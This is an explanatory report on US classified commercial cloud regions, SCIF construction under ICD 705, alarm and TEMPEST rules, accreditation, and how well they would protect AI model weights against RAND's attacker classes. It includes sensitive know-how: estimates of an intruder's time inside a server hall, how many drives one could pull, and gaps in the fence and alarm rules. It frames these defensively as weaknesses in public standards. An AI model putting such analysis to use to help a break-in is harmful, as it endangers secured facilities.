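# Classified government cloud regions and the upper limit of commercial data-center security

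## What a classified cloud region is and who runs one

A classified cloud region is a group of data centers that a commercial company runs solely for US government work at the Secret or Top Secret level. Agencies rent storage and computing there much as businesses do from an ordinary cloud, but the region has no connection to the internet, and government officials must approve both the building and the system inside it. Amazon opened the first one in 2014. Microsoft and Oracle have since built their own, and Google sells a self-contained version of its cloud for the same purpose. Most customers are intelligence agencies and parts of the Defense Department, though others are joining them. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, announced that it had set up a cloud environment with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data, the category that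 covers nuclear weapons information (NNSA, 2026).

These are probably the most heavily protected data centers in commercial hands, so they are of interest beyond intelligence work. An advanced AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A law or treaty on advanced AI might also restrict what the chips in a data center may be used for, and someone other than the operator would then have to be able to enforce or verify the restriction. Anyone who wants to guard such chips or files against a foreign intelligence service will eventually ask how the government already protects its own secrets.

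### Secret, Top Secret and the controls on top

US officials classify information by how much damage to national security they would expect from its disclosure. The levels are Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage," Secret for "serious damage," and Confidential for lesser harm. A person may see classified information only if their job requires that information and they hold a clearance, which is the government's decision, after an investigation, to allow them access up to a given level.

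Some material carries further controls. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material, typically about sources and methods, that the government divides into compartments and grants access to one compartment at a time. Special access programs (SAPs) put similar limits on information about particular weapons, operations or technologies. A Top Secret clearance does not automatically give an engineer access to either. These controls make it harder to run a cloud, because clouds save money by putting many customers on the same machines. The walls and guards that keep outsiders away from the servers cannot separate one customer's compartments from another's.

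The information's classification level also determines which approval a provider needs. The Defense Department grades clouds by Impact Level, and the highest, Impact Level 6 (IL6), covers information only up to Secret. For Top Secret work, providers cite ICD 503, the intelligence directive under which officials authorize a system to operate. Oracle lists a separate authorization for Top Secret workloads, but it also blurs the distinction by describing its regions as IL6-authorized environments for both Secret and Top Secret workloads.

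### Regions, air gaps and SCIFs

"Region" is a standard term in cloud computing. Microsoft defines it as a set of data centers within a perimeter set by latency (the delay in passing data between them) and connected by a dedicated network, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021). Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), further divides each region into availability zones, each made up of separate data centers with redundant power and networking.

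The layers let a customer's system survive the loss of a building. Within a region, customers can copy data synchronously, meaning that a write counts as finished only when the second zone has it too. Copying between regions is asynchronous because of the distance, so the second copy trails slightly behind the first. Amazon's two Top Secret regions are over 1,000 miles apart, and a signal in optical fiber takes about 16 milliseconds to travel that far and back, which is a long time for a busy database to wait on every write. For a guard force or an inspector, a region is a group of buildings and the fiber between them, all of which need protection.

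Under an official US definition, reprinted by the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), two systems are separated by an air gap if they have no physical connection and data moves between them only by hand, under human control. Cloud providers use the term more loosely. Their regions have no link to the internet or the company's ordinary network, but they do connect to classified government networks. Oracle (2024) is the most explicit about these connections. Its regions connect to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret traffic, and to JWICS, the equivalent for Top Secret intelligence. Software updates arrive from less classified networks through cross-domain solutions, tested devices that move data between networks of different classification under fixed rules. Microsoft likewise advertises its Top Secret cloud as "natively connected to classified networks".

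An air-gapped region is still connected to other networks. An attacker on the open internet has no direct path in, but someone already on SIPRNet, whether a legitimate user or an intruder, faces no air gap and has to get past only logins and access rules. If a cross-domain device passes updates automatically, that interface does not meet the official definition of an air gap, even if the provider markets the whole region as air-gapped.

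A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building that the government has accredited for handling SCI. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes SCIFs as sealed rooms for storing and analyzing classified intelligence, and many are just a conference room or one floor of an office. A classified data center applies the same idea to halls full of servers. The construction standard is ICD 705, another intelligence directive. Secret information outside the SCI system does not need a SCIF, yet Microsoft cites ICD 705 for both its Secret and Top Secret facilities. So it has either gone beyond the minimum for Secret information or wants to be able to handle SCI in its Secret facilities.

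### The four providers

Amazon has the longest record. Its first cloud for government customers, GovCloud, opened in 2011 for unclassified work. AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* gives the later dates: Top Secret-East in 2014, a Secret region in 2017, Top Secret-West in 2021, and a second Secret region, Secret-West, live since October 22, 2025. Amazon calls Top Secret-East the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work, which is consistent with Microsoft's Top Secret regions arriving seven years later.

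In the newest change to who may use these regions, Amazon opened its Secret cloud on June 30, 2026, to defense contractors for classified work that the contractors themselves own (Konkel, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, 2026). According to Amazon, these companies generally had to build and maintain classified computer rooms on their own premises before then. They can now run private lines from their existing secure sites into the Secret-East region. The service has a provisional IL6 authorization, and contractors get approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency under the same framework that governs their in-house classified systems. Northrop Grumman was the first user. The service appeals to contractors because Amazon promises new environments in days, while buying hardware and completing building work used to take months. But each private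 line ends in a building that Amazon does not run, and a weakness there could give an attacker a path toward the region.

Microsoft began offering classified regions of its cloud, Azure, at the Secret level. Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Government Secret private preview and expansion of DoD IL5* described two regions more than 500 miles apart, operated by cleared US citizens. Microsoft announced a third when it later obtained IL6 approval, and has since described the service as spanning three regions. It is unclear whether the third is operating, because Microsoft's standing page for national security customers still lists two new regions and "a third announced region", though that text may be out of date. On August 16, 2021, Microsoft announced that its Top Secret cloud had authorization to operate and was generally available, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft unwraps top secret cloud*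 (2021). It started with more than 60 services in "multiple" regions, but Microsoft did not say how many regions.

Instead of named regions, Google sells Google Distributed Cloud, an air-gapped package of hardware and software that can run in Google's own data centers or at a forward military site. A smaller version fits in a rugged carrying case and can stay disconnected indefinitely. The first classified approval, in 2024, allowed intelligence agencies to use the hosted version for Secret and Top Secret missions and the Defense Department to use it for Top Secret missions (Palmer, 2024, *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*). Authorization at IL6, the Defense Department's Secret level, followed on May 28, 2025 (Palmer, 2025, *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*).

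In both announcements, Google says that agencies host, control and manage their own infrastructure, but in the later one it adds that Google physically houses and manages the platform. Who is in charge of the machines presumably varies from site to site. According to the 2025 announcement, Google's Gemini models were by then available at both IL6 and Top Secret. A system without an internet connection cannot use a model that runs in an ordinary data center, so the weights of a leading commercial model must already have been stored inside a classified boundary.

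Oracle describes its National Security Regions as identical to its full commercial regions except for their isolation. They accept Secret, Top Secret, SCI and SAP work. Cleared engineers run them around the clock from dedicated operations centers, and the ticketing system for reporting faults is also on the classified networks. Neither Oracle's 2024 datasheet nor its current product page gives opening dates or the number of regions.

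The table compares the offerings in the providers' own terms. "No statement" means only that the provider's pages on that cloud don't address the point.

| Cloud | Level | Approvals | Staffing | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret | Top Secret | ICD 503 | Round-the-clock support by cleared US citizens | "Complete physical and network isolation"; private lines from customers' networks |
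| AWS Secret | Secret | IL6, ICD 503 | No statement | Private lines from customers' networks |
| Microsoft Top Secret | Top Secret | ICD 503; ICD 705 for facilities | US citizens | Air-gapped; separate fiber; direct links to classified networks |
| Microsoft Secret | Secret | IL6 (provisional), ICD 503; ICD 705 for facilities | Cleared US citizens | Dedicated regions; direct links to classified networks |
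| Google Distributed Cloud | Secret and Top Secret | Top Secret and Secret authorizations (2024), IL6 (2025) | No statement | Air-gapped |
| Oracle National Security Regions | Secret, Top Secret, SCI, SAP | IL6, ICD 503; ICD 705 for facilities | US citizens with the highest clearances | No link to the internet or Oracle's internal networks; links to SIPRNet and JWICS |

CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest AI laboratories, may soon join the companies that run classified regions. On July 30, 2026, it announced with the contractor Leidos that it would run its platform inside data centers with SCIF accreditation. Leidos is to handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations, which Constantin says a commercial cloud company cannot do for itself. Constantin sees clearance, not chips, as the bottleneck. If the plan goes ahead, it would put a company that specializes in AI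 computing into a field that general-purpose clouds have led so far.

### What outsiders can and cannot know

Nearly everything in the table is a vendor's claim about its own services, though some of it has outside support. NNSA, a government agency, has itself announced that it works with Amazon at the Secret level. The Army's chief information officer, quoted in Amazon's announcement of Secret-West, welcomed the region as a backup site for combat systems. Such statements are good evidence that the regions exist and that agencies trust them with real work, but they don't show who is in the server halls at any given time or how complete the isolation is.

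Other facts are not public. Carahsoft's *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, a reseller's summary, places Microsoft's Top Secret regions at "undisclosed locations" in the continental United States. Amazon and Microsoft publish minimum distances between regions but no addresses. The four providers' public descriptions omit the number of buildings, their electrical power, and how many servers and AI chips they hold. This secrecy makes sense against an attacker who first has to find the target, but it conflicts with arms-control practice, in which an inspector would normally begin with an address and a count of the chips.

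### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Secret and Top Secret grade the information. They do not measure how strong an attacker the protection around it could stop, and for that a different scale is useful. RAND (2024), a US research organization, drew one up in a study of how to keep AI model weights from being stolen. It sorted attackers into five classes by people, time, money and access, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that each should withstand. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the attacker classes unchanged:

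- SL1 is for amateurs: one person with limited professional skill, several days and up to $1,000.
- SL2 is for professional opportunists: one broadly capable person with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some attack tools already in hand.
- SL3 is for criminal syndicates, meaning about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It also covers insiders, who have far less money but legitimate access.
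- SL4 is for the standard operations of leading state services: around 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 of these a year.
- SL5 is for the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND pictures 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, and up to $1 billion.

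RAND's claim is weaker for SL5 than for SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of those in its own. RAND also wrote a benchmark for each level, which lists the measures it thought were the minimum and includes those from all lower levels. Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI is one of 17 measures that first appear at SL5. The others include formal verification of key hardware components, supervision of everyone who enters, strong limits on who may supply hardware, and eight independent layers of security.

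A Top Secret region has more than a seventeenth of what SL5 takes, because it also has guards and a separate network, which RAND lists as separate items. But RAND clearly did not regard Top Secret/SCI protection as sufficient. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), has since taken its name and target from RAND's top level.

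The scale rests on judgment, including interviews RAND held with 32 experts, six of them government national security staff. They mostly agreed about the lower levels but often disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore more useful for stating a security claim precisely than for proving it.

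Classified cloud regions may not offer the most protection a commercial data center can have, as measured on RAND's scale. They have operated for more than a decade and need government approval that ordinary clouds do not. But RAND's top level includes measures that none of the four providers advertises, and the regions' standards were designed for purposes other than protecting model weights.

It is also unclear whether a classified region offers the right kind of protection for regulated AI chips. In a classified region, the government owns the secrets, approves the building and clears the staff, and the company wants to keep its customer. The threat is a foreign intelligence service or an employee working for one. RAND's analysis also takes the operator's point of view. It covers the theft of weights from an AI company by attackers ranging from amateurs and insiders to state services,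 and it mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign. Rules for regulated AI chips need to hold even if the operator tries to break them. Under a treaty, they might also have to hold against the host government, which supplies the guards and clearances in a classified region. A building secured against foreign spies could still give a foreign inspector no way to tell what its chips were doing.

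## How the building is designed and constructed

Two documents govern how a SCIF is built. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the principles in *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center gives the details, down to the spacing of screws, in *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). That edition, version 1.5.1, still applies, though a revision is coming, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026).

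Builders describe each SCIF to the government on a long checklist, but the completed checklists for the cloud regions aren't public. Outsiders therefore can't see what Microsoft or Oracle built, although both companies cite the standard and its requirements are public.

Fisher (2026), who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, writes in *Modernizing the Secure Area* that most SCIFs look ordinary except for their heavy doors, strange locks and absence of phones. They range from the size of a shipping container to a whole building. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* estimates that they cost $350 to $1,000 per square foot. The standard developed around rooms where people read, talk and lock things away, but a server hall has to meet the same rules.

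### Assessing the site

A project starts with a risk assessment by the accrediting official, the government officer who will eventually approve the facility, and the site security manager, who runs security during the work. They assess who might attack the site, where it is weak, how likely an attack is and how much harm a successful one would do. They also have to find out who else occupies the building and those next to it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants the security plans agreed before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts.

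The assessment can change the requirements. If a site can't meet a rule as written, the official may accept another method that protects just as well, although a few tested items, such as the combination lock, can't be replaced with untested ones. An agency that wants to exceed the standard must also request a waiver and document the risk that justifies it. ICD 705 is therefore closer to a fixed specification than to a minimum that builders can freely improve on. Anyone who wanted thicker walls for a store of AI model weights than for an intelligence archive would have to justify them.

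The official also decides whether the site has "security in depth," meaning outer layers that raise the chance of catching an intruder before they reach the SCIF. One layer is enough, and it may be a base or company compound with its own response force, a building with controlled entrances, alarmed offices around the SCIF, or just a fence with a controlled gate. If the site has security in depth, the official may allow lighter walls and a slower response to alarms. It is optional in the United States and mandatory abroad. Most commercial data centers would presumably qualify because of their fences alone.

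### Guarding the building site

Before the construction contract is awarded, the site security manager writes a construction security plan and the accrediting official approves it. The plan covers how to protect the drawings, who may enter the site and how guards will check them, for example with identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. If drawings are identified as a SCIF's, ODNI forbids sending or posting them unencrypted on unprotected systems. Builders who enter an operating SCIF need clearances or a cleared escort, unless a barrier separates them from the area in use.

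Builders working on a new site inside the United States don't need security clearances. Under the specifications, US companies should do the work using US citizens, but permanent residents and certain protected groups, such as refugees, are also allowed, with extra safeguards for anyone who isn't a citizen. Alarm installers must be citizens. The domestic chapter has no separate rules for buying, shipping or storing materials.

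The rules are much stricter abroad, and they tighten further as the State Department's rating of the local technical threat (the danger from bugging and similar methods) rises. Nobody from a country with the worst rating may work on the project. US citizens and firms normally do the general construction. Workers who close up the walls, hang wallboard and paint need Secret clearances in countries with a low or medium threat, and Top Secret clearances where the threat is higher. Someone could most easily hide a device during these jobs, and nobody could see it afterward.

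Uncleared workers may still install major utilities while construction surveillance technicians watch them. The technicians hold Top Secret clearances and know both the building trades and how listening devices are planted. They watch the points where pipes and cables enter the perimeter, as well as the filling of the trenches. Projects don't need the technicians if the contractors hold Top Secret clearances. Cleared American guards control the gates, screen uncleared workers and vehicles, and search the site at random. If a worker leaves the project under unusual circumstances, the site security manager must report it.

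The overseas rules for materials assume that a supplier might tamper with a delivery if it knows the destination. Cleared US citizens may randomly pick up to 35 percent of a general shipment of building materials for the SCIF where the threat is low or medium, and up to 25 percent where it is higher. They may take more only if they can inspect each item. At 25 percent, a single bugged beam has a one-in-four chance of ending up in the SCIF. But if an adversary bugs ten beams, the chance that at least one gets in rises to about 94 percent. Random selection therefore protects much less well against an adversary who controls the factory than against one who can tamper with only a few pieces.

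When materials are too hard to inspect, staff can ship them from the United States under a courier's constant control or in containers that reveal tampering. If a courier loses sight of the shipment, the project can't use it. Cleared buyers may also buy such items off the shelf from local shops, without advance notice or any mention of a SCIF, and should avoid returning to the same shop too often. Cleared guards then protect all the materials in a locked storage area until they are needed.

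The previous edition of the specifications, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), includes a checklist for materials that staff can inspect. The inspection options are X-ray, ultrasound, metal detection, visual inspection and destructive testing, and the checklist covers ordinary items such as wallboard, raised flooring and precast concrete.

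### The Moscow embassy

In 1979 the United States began building a new embassy office in Moscow under an agreement that let Soviet workers precast the concrete parts off site. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compared that project with the Soviet embassy being built in Washington at about the same time.

In Washington, the Soviets accepted only concrete poured on site, inspected all materials before use and assigned about 30 people to watch 100 American workers. In Moscow, Soviet factories cast the concrete with no American present, and 20 to 30 US Navy construction specialists watched 600 to 800 Soviet laborers. That is one watcher for every 20 to 40 workers, compared with about one for every three in Washington. The American managers put the schedule ahead of inspections. Their blueprints named almost every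 office, which showed the builders where the sensitive rooms would be.

US intelligence agencies had expected to neutralize any bugs they found. They had signs of trouble by 1982, but work went on until August 1985, when the building was 65 percent complete. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports that inspectors found steel reinforcing bars altered to act as transmitters, devices placed where beams met and a power source buried in a wall. Workers had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners and metal detectors.

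The Senate committee recommended demolishing the embassy building. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans for the bugs and some of the devices. Strauss replied that if he used the building, people would believe Bakatin had kept back a quarter of the bugs. The United States eventually removed the top floors and replaced them, using contractors with Top Secret clearances and materials that armed guards escorted from Finland. Sensitive work moved into the new floors, while the old floors below were used for public and low-security functions. The embassy opened in May 2000 and cost more than $370 million.

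Most of this account comes from American sources, and the 1987 report withheld the technical details, but Bakatin's visit confirms the main fact. The case shows why searching a finished building is a poor substitute for monitoring its construction. Inspectors can't show that they have found every device, and even the culprit's confession didn't settle whether they had.

The current overseas rules address nearly every mistake the United States made in building its Moscow embassy, but they do not apply by default to a data center in the United States. ODNI requires construction surveillance technicians only abroad, so an uncleared electrician can work in an unfinished American data hall with only the checks in the construction plan. The lighter rule is reasonable in that a foreign intelligence service has far less hold over American contractors than the KGB had over Soviet ones. It would be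 harder to justify if the attacker belonged to the most capable class in RAND's ranking.

Commercial builders also like factory-made wall panels and power units, which save time on site. The specifications don't forbid them, but parts made elsewhere are still subject to security review. The specifications also warn that manufacturers' claims to have built a modular unit to SCIF standards may be wrong.

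### The finished shell

The perimeter includes the floor and ceiling as well as the walls. The walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, and builders may not anchor them to any raised floor or hanging ceiling in between. Every part of the perimeter must visibly show if someone has broken through, including the sections of wall hidden below a raised floor or above a hanging ceiling. This is presumably why builders must finish and paint the walls to their full height.

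How strong the wall must be depends largely on how SCI is stored when staff go home. Under closed storage, staff lock all of it in government-approved safes. Under open storage, they may leave it out, so the room itself must provide the protection a safe otherwise would.

Three suggested walls cover most cases:

- Wall A is for closed storage, for SCIFs with staff present day and night, and for open storage with security in depth. It has three layers of ⅝-inch wallboard on metal or wooden studs, with soundproofing between them.
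- Wall B is for open storage without security in depth. It adds a steel mesh, which builders weld or screw to the studs every six inches.
- Wall C is an alternative to Wall B, with half-inch plywood in place of the mesh.

Wall A is basically a well-made office partition. Brick or concrete is also acceptable if it is at least as strong. The specifications also describe a vault with eight inches of reinforced concrete on every side, but an ordinary SCIF in the United States doesn't need one.

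A SCIF can have only one main entrance. Its door is 1¾ inches thick, made of solid wood or steel, and has an approved deadbolt and combination lock, an automatic closer and hinges that nobody can take apart from outside. During the day, someone at the door may recognize people by sight. Otherwise, an electronic system has to check two of the following three: a card, a PIN or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. The system may admit an unauthorized person no more than once in 10,000 tries and reject an authorized one no more than once in 1,000. The manufacturer certifies those rates in writing. Once the SCIF is empty, the electronic system does not count as a lock, so staff must secure the door with the combination lock.

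The specifications call for as few pipes, cables and ducts as possible because each one makes a hole in the shell. An air duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches needs steel bars or a grille, and a hatch for checking that they are intact, unless the opening is less than six inches across in one direction. Electrical services should enter at a single point, and so should communications cables, as far as possible. Staff must account for each communications cable and label what it does. Pipes and cables that serve another part of the building may not pass through without approval.

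Where people discuss secrets, the shell also has to contain sound. The usual rating, sound transmission class 45, means someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Rooms with amplified sound, such as those for video conferences, need class 50, at which even a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible outside. Construction that meets these ratings protects against a passerby with ordinary hearing. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center notes that the ratings aren't meant to stop deliberate interception with technical equipment.

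### Alarms and the response clock

An alarm system protects the SCIF when nobody is inside, using switches on the perimeter doors and motion sensors in the areas an intruder could reasonably enter. Testers check a motion sensor by walking four steps at one step per second, and the alarm must sound in at least three of every four tries. A door switch must trip before the door opens by more than the door's thickness. The system needs 24 hours of backup power, and its signals to the monitoring station normally travel over encrypted lines.

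Each alarm zone may give only one false alarm in 30 days. If it gives more, technicians must find the cause. In 1985, staff from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that frequent false alarms at the old Moscow embassy had led people to respond with less urgency.

Guards must reach a closed-storage SCIF in the United States within 15 minutes of an alarm. For open storage, they have 15 minutes if the site has security in depth and five if it doesn't. They hold the site until someone with access to SCI arrives to inspect the inside, normally within an hour. The rules on alarm response don't specify how many guards must come or how they should be armed.

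The overseas chapters credit Walls B and C with five minutes of protection against forced entry. The specifications give no time for Wall A, so two minutes is a guess. If an intruder cuts through the wall of an empty server hall, the delay helps the guards only after an alarm has sounded, because nobody is on the way before then. The intruder's time inside is the guards' response time minus the delay that remains after the first alarm.

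| Wall and outer layers | First alarm | Delay still ahead of the intruder | Guards arrive after alarm | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall B or C, no outer layer | As the intruder enters the hall | 0 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wall B or C, no outer layer | As the cutting starts | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Wall A, fence without an alarm | As the intruder enters the hall | 0 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
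| Wall A, alarmed fence three minutes' walk from the hall | At the fence | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |

Since the required sensors are inside the hall, the alarm may well not sound until the intruder enters. In that case, a stronger wall doesn't reduce the time the intruder has inside before guards arrive. Another weakness in the rules is that a fence with a controlled gate can count as security in depth even if nothing on it detects a climber. The site can then be allowed both a lighter wall and ten more minutes for guards to respond. The accrediting official can refuse these allowances, and a real cloud region probably has cameras and patrols as well, but the standard doesn't require them.

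If it takes ten seconds to pull a drive out of a server, one intruder could remove 90 drives in 15 minutes or 30 in five, and fewer if that time had to include the escape. Encryption might make the drives useless to the thief. Attaching a small device to a cable might be quicker, though the alarm would prompt a search for it. The intruder could also smash the machines, which takes no skill.

ODNI requires the perimeter to be a barrier to forced entry, but it would hold for minutes at best. The specifications' stated purpose is to protect SCI against revealing emissions and accidental disclosure, and to detect unauthorized entry. They offer little protection against an armed team willing to set off the alarm. Where hostile action is a serious risk, they call for keeping as little SCI on site as possible, and emergency plans cover how to destroy it. A cloud region can hardly minimize what it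 holds, since customers pay it to store data.

Detection is also less useful for some secrets than for others. An intelligence agency that learns of a break-in can change its codes and warn its sources. The owner of stolen model weights has no comparable remedy, because the thief can keep using the copy.

### Emissions

An intruder may be able to obtain data without entering the building. Electronic equipment switches electric currents on and off, and a changing current produces a changing electromagnetic field. Wires and circuit boards act as small antennas and radiate some of that energy as radio waves. Because the currents vary with the data, the waves can carry traces of it. The same disturbances can also travel out along power cables or pass into nearby wires and pipes.

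Engineers at Bell Labs discovered during the Second World War that encryption machines revealed patterns in the messages, according to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*. TEMPEST, once a secret codeword, is now the general name for this problem and its countermeasures. A government-certified specialist, called the TEMPEST authority, reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends the countermeasures it needs.

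Distance is the simplest protection against someone intercepting radio signals from a data hall. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver ten times farther away picks up a hundredth as much. A hall in the middle of a large fenced site gets much of its protection this way, provided the operator controls the surrounding land well enough to find a listener.

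Where there isn't enough distance, builders add shielding, usually foil or metal sheet in the walls, floor and ceiling. The result is close to a Faraday cage, a conducting box that blocks electromagnetic fields. Gaps around doors, vents and pipes weaken the shielding. ODNI advises planning any shielding from the start, because adding it to a finished building costs far more.

DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) gives the target under the new rules as a signal reduction of at least 40 decibels from 10 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, tested by an outside firm. A 40-decibel reduction lets through one ten-thousandth of the power. For ordinary radio waves in open air, this has the same effect as moving the listener from 10 meters away to a kilometer.

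This target probably doesn't bind anyone yet. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) also treats built-in shielding as a requirement already in force, but version 1.5.1 leaves the decision to the TEMPEST authority, and that version still applies, according to Cushman & Wakefield. Some customers have gone further on their own. The Navy has required shielding in all its new SCIFs since July 2023, according to the security firm Adamo Security.

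Shielding doesn't stop signals that leave by wire. Filters on the power lines let the low-frequency mains current through and block higher-frequency signals that might carry data. Metal pipes and ducts may need grounding, or a non-conducting section where they cross the wall. Builders also keep unclassified phone and data lines physically apart from classified equipment, since stray signals can leak onto an ordinary phone line and travel out of the building. They remove unused metal wires or ground them where they enter. Optical fiber avoids much of this problem because it carries light and doesn't pick up stray electrical signals.

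Fisher's claim that a properly built SCIF is immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping goes too far, at least for version 1.5.1 of the specifications. That version makes shielding depend on a specialist's judgment and rates soundproofing by what the unaided ear can hear. A hall with thousands of servers may be harder to eavesdrop on than an office with one computer, because so many machines are transmitting at once, but the specifications don't treat that as a countermeasure.

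### Office rules in a server hall

Running servers can't be locked in a safe every evening as paper can, which rules out closed storage, so a classified hall has to work as open storage or as a SCIF with staff present around the clock. Relying on staff can leave parts of a large hall unwatched, because the alarm system has to protect a SCIF only when it is unoccupied, and a few technicians can't see every aisle. Amazon and Oracle advertise round-the-clock staffing, but that doesn't establish that anyone is among the servers at night. An accrediting official could require the operator to keep motion sensors armed in the empty parts of the hall, which the specifications allow.

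Data centers commonly have raised floors with cables and cooling air running underneath, and an intruder could crawl through that space. The specifications mention motion sensors below false floors only as something an official may require at higher-threat sites abroad. For a server hall in the United States, any requirement for these sensors would have to come from the general rule to cover any area with reasonable access.

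The rules on openings also suit server halls badly. A server hall needs far more cooling than an office, which needs only a few modest ducts. Bars and hatches can protect large openings, but each opening also complicates the shielding. Under the specifications, electrical services "should" enter at one point, but cloud companies bring in power by separate routes so that one fault can't stop the whole hall. The word "should" presumably allows an official to agree to more than one entry point.

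Sound ratings are the easiest mismatch to fix. If nobody discusses classified information in the data hall, the operator can declare it a non-discussion area and skip most of the sound-rating requirements.

Separating compartments is harder. The specifications describe areas within a SCIF where only people with access to a particular compartment may work, and much of the advice is about shielding computer screens by turning monitors away from the door, fitting privacy filters and putting up partitions. These measures don't help when two customers share a server. An operator could give a compartment its own locked room of machines with a card reader on the door, although the rules don't allow that room to have an independent alarm.

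Other rules suit data centers well. When a SCIF fills a whole building, guards check people at the building's outer perimeter, as large data centers already do. Operators also have to list every outside connection to the systems that control cooling, lighting and backup power, and explain how they protect each one. This matters more in a server hall than in an office, because an attacker who got into those controls could shut down the computers and not just the air conditioning.

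## How the government approves and inspects a region

A finished data center can't hold classified information until a government official accredits the building, and the computers inside need a separate authorization to operate. For a SCIF that processes SCI on computers, the Defense Department's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012, amended 2020) requires one accreditation of the building for physical security and another for TEMPEST.

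| Approval | Who signs | Main evidence | When they return | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | An intelligence agency's accrediting official | Checklist, plans, alarm tests, inspection | At least every five years | Corrections, closure, removal of all SCI |
| Emissions | TEMPEST authority | Review of the site and equipment | After a major change | Shielding, filters, measurements |
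| System, intelligence work | An intelligence agency's authorizing official | Security plan, test report, list of unfixed weaknesses | Periodically, with monitoring in between | Fixes, limits on use, disconnection |
| System, Secret defense work | Defense Information Systems Agency for the cloud service; the customer's own official for what runs on it | The same kinds of document | Commonly within three years, with monitoring in between | Fixes, limits on use, disconnection |

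### Getting a building accredited

ICD 705, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), lets the head of each intelligence agency accredit SCIFs or delegate the job to one named official. In the Defense Department, that official works for the Defense Intelligence Agency. The National Security Agency, the agency that runs spy satellites, and the agency that analyzes their images accredit their own facilities. Cloud providers usually cite ICD 705 without naming the agency that accredited each building, so outsiders can't tell which agency inspected it.

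A company needs a government sponsor to get a SCIF accredited. In the Defense Department, a senior security or intelligence official must first certify that there is a clear operational need that no existing SCIF would meet. The organization making the request must certify that it can staff and pay for the facility throughout its life. A contractor's accreditation ends with its contract, after a period for closing the site. A private AI laboratory with no classified work therefore couldn't get its data center accredited, even if the building met every rule.

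DIA expects the construction security plan and risk assessment when the design is 30 percent complete, and it advises against starting work until it has reviewed the plans. The main document is the builders' checklist. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's 2020 version is 21 pages long and consists mostly of tick boxes and short descriptions. Applicants fill in details such as the height of the fence and the gap under any raised floor, and state whether the builders followed the security plan.

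As the building nears completion, the applicant sends DIA the final checklist, the alarm specifications and test results, and a plan for catastrophic failure. Sites outside military bases also need a third-party certificate that covers only the alarms. It is issued under UL 2050, a standard from the testing company UL for alarm systems at classified sites.

The official then issues a letter of accreditation. Under ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), the letter identifies the facility and its storage type, lists any waivers and states that the facility meets the physical and technical standards. Since March 2022 it has also had to include any expiration date, according to Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*.

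The rules differ on how much the government must inspect for itself. ODNI requires the accrediting official or a designee to inspect a SCIF before accrediting it. The Department of Defense says only that DIA's accreditors may need to inspect "in some instances." Both rules can be met if someone closer to the site inspects it and DIA decides from the paperwork, in which case the official who signs the accreditation may never have seen the site.

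### Checking for emissions and hidden devices

The TEMPEST authority chooses countermeasures based on the location, the equipment and the information. SCIFs on military bases in the United States normally need only controlled space around them and separate wiring for classified and unclassified equipment. The Department of Defense expects most facilities that are off base or share a wall with a non-government neighbor to need more countermeasures. That group would include any cloud region on ordinary commercial land. Projects can't add expensive measures such as shielding without DIA's approval.

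ODNI's standard calls for the TEMPEST authority to verify the countermeasures. In the Defense Department, however, the authority issues its accreditation once the facility acknowledges that it has put them in place. DIA may require instrument measurements if the controlled space is small or the equipment is likely to radiate strongly. Without those measurements, the government relies largely on the operator's acknowledgment.

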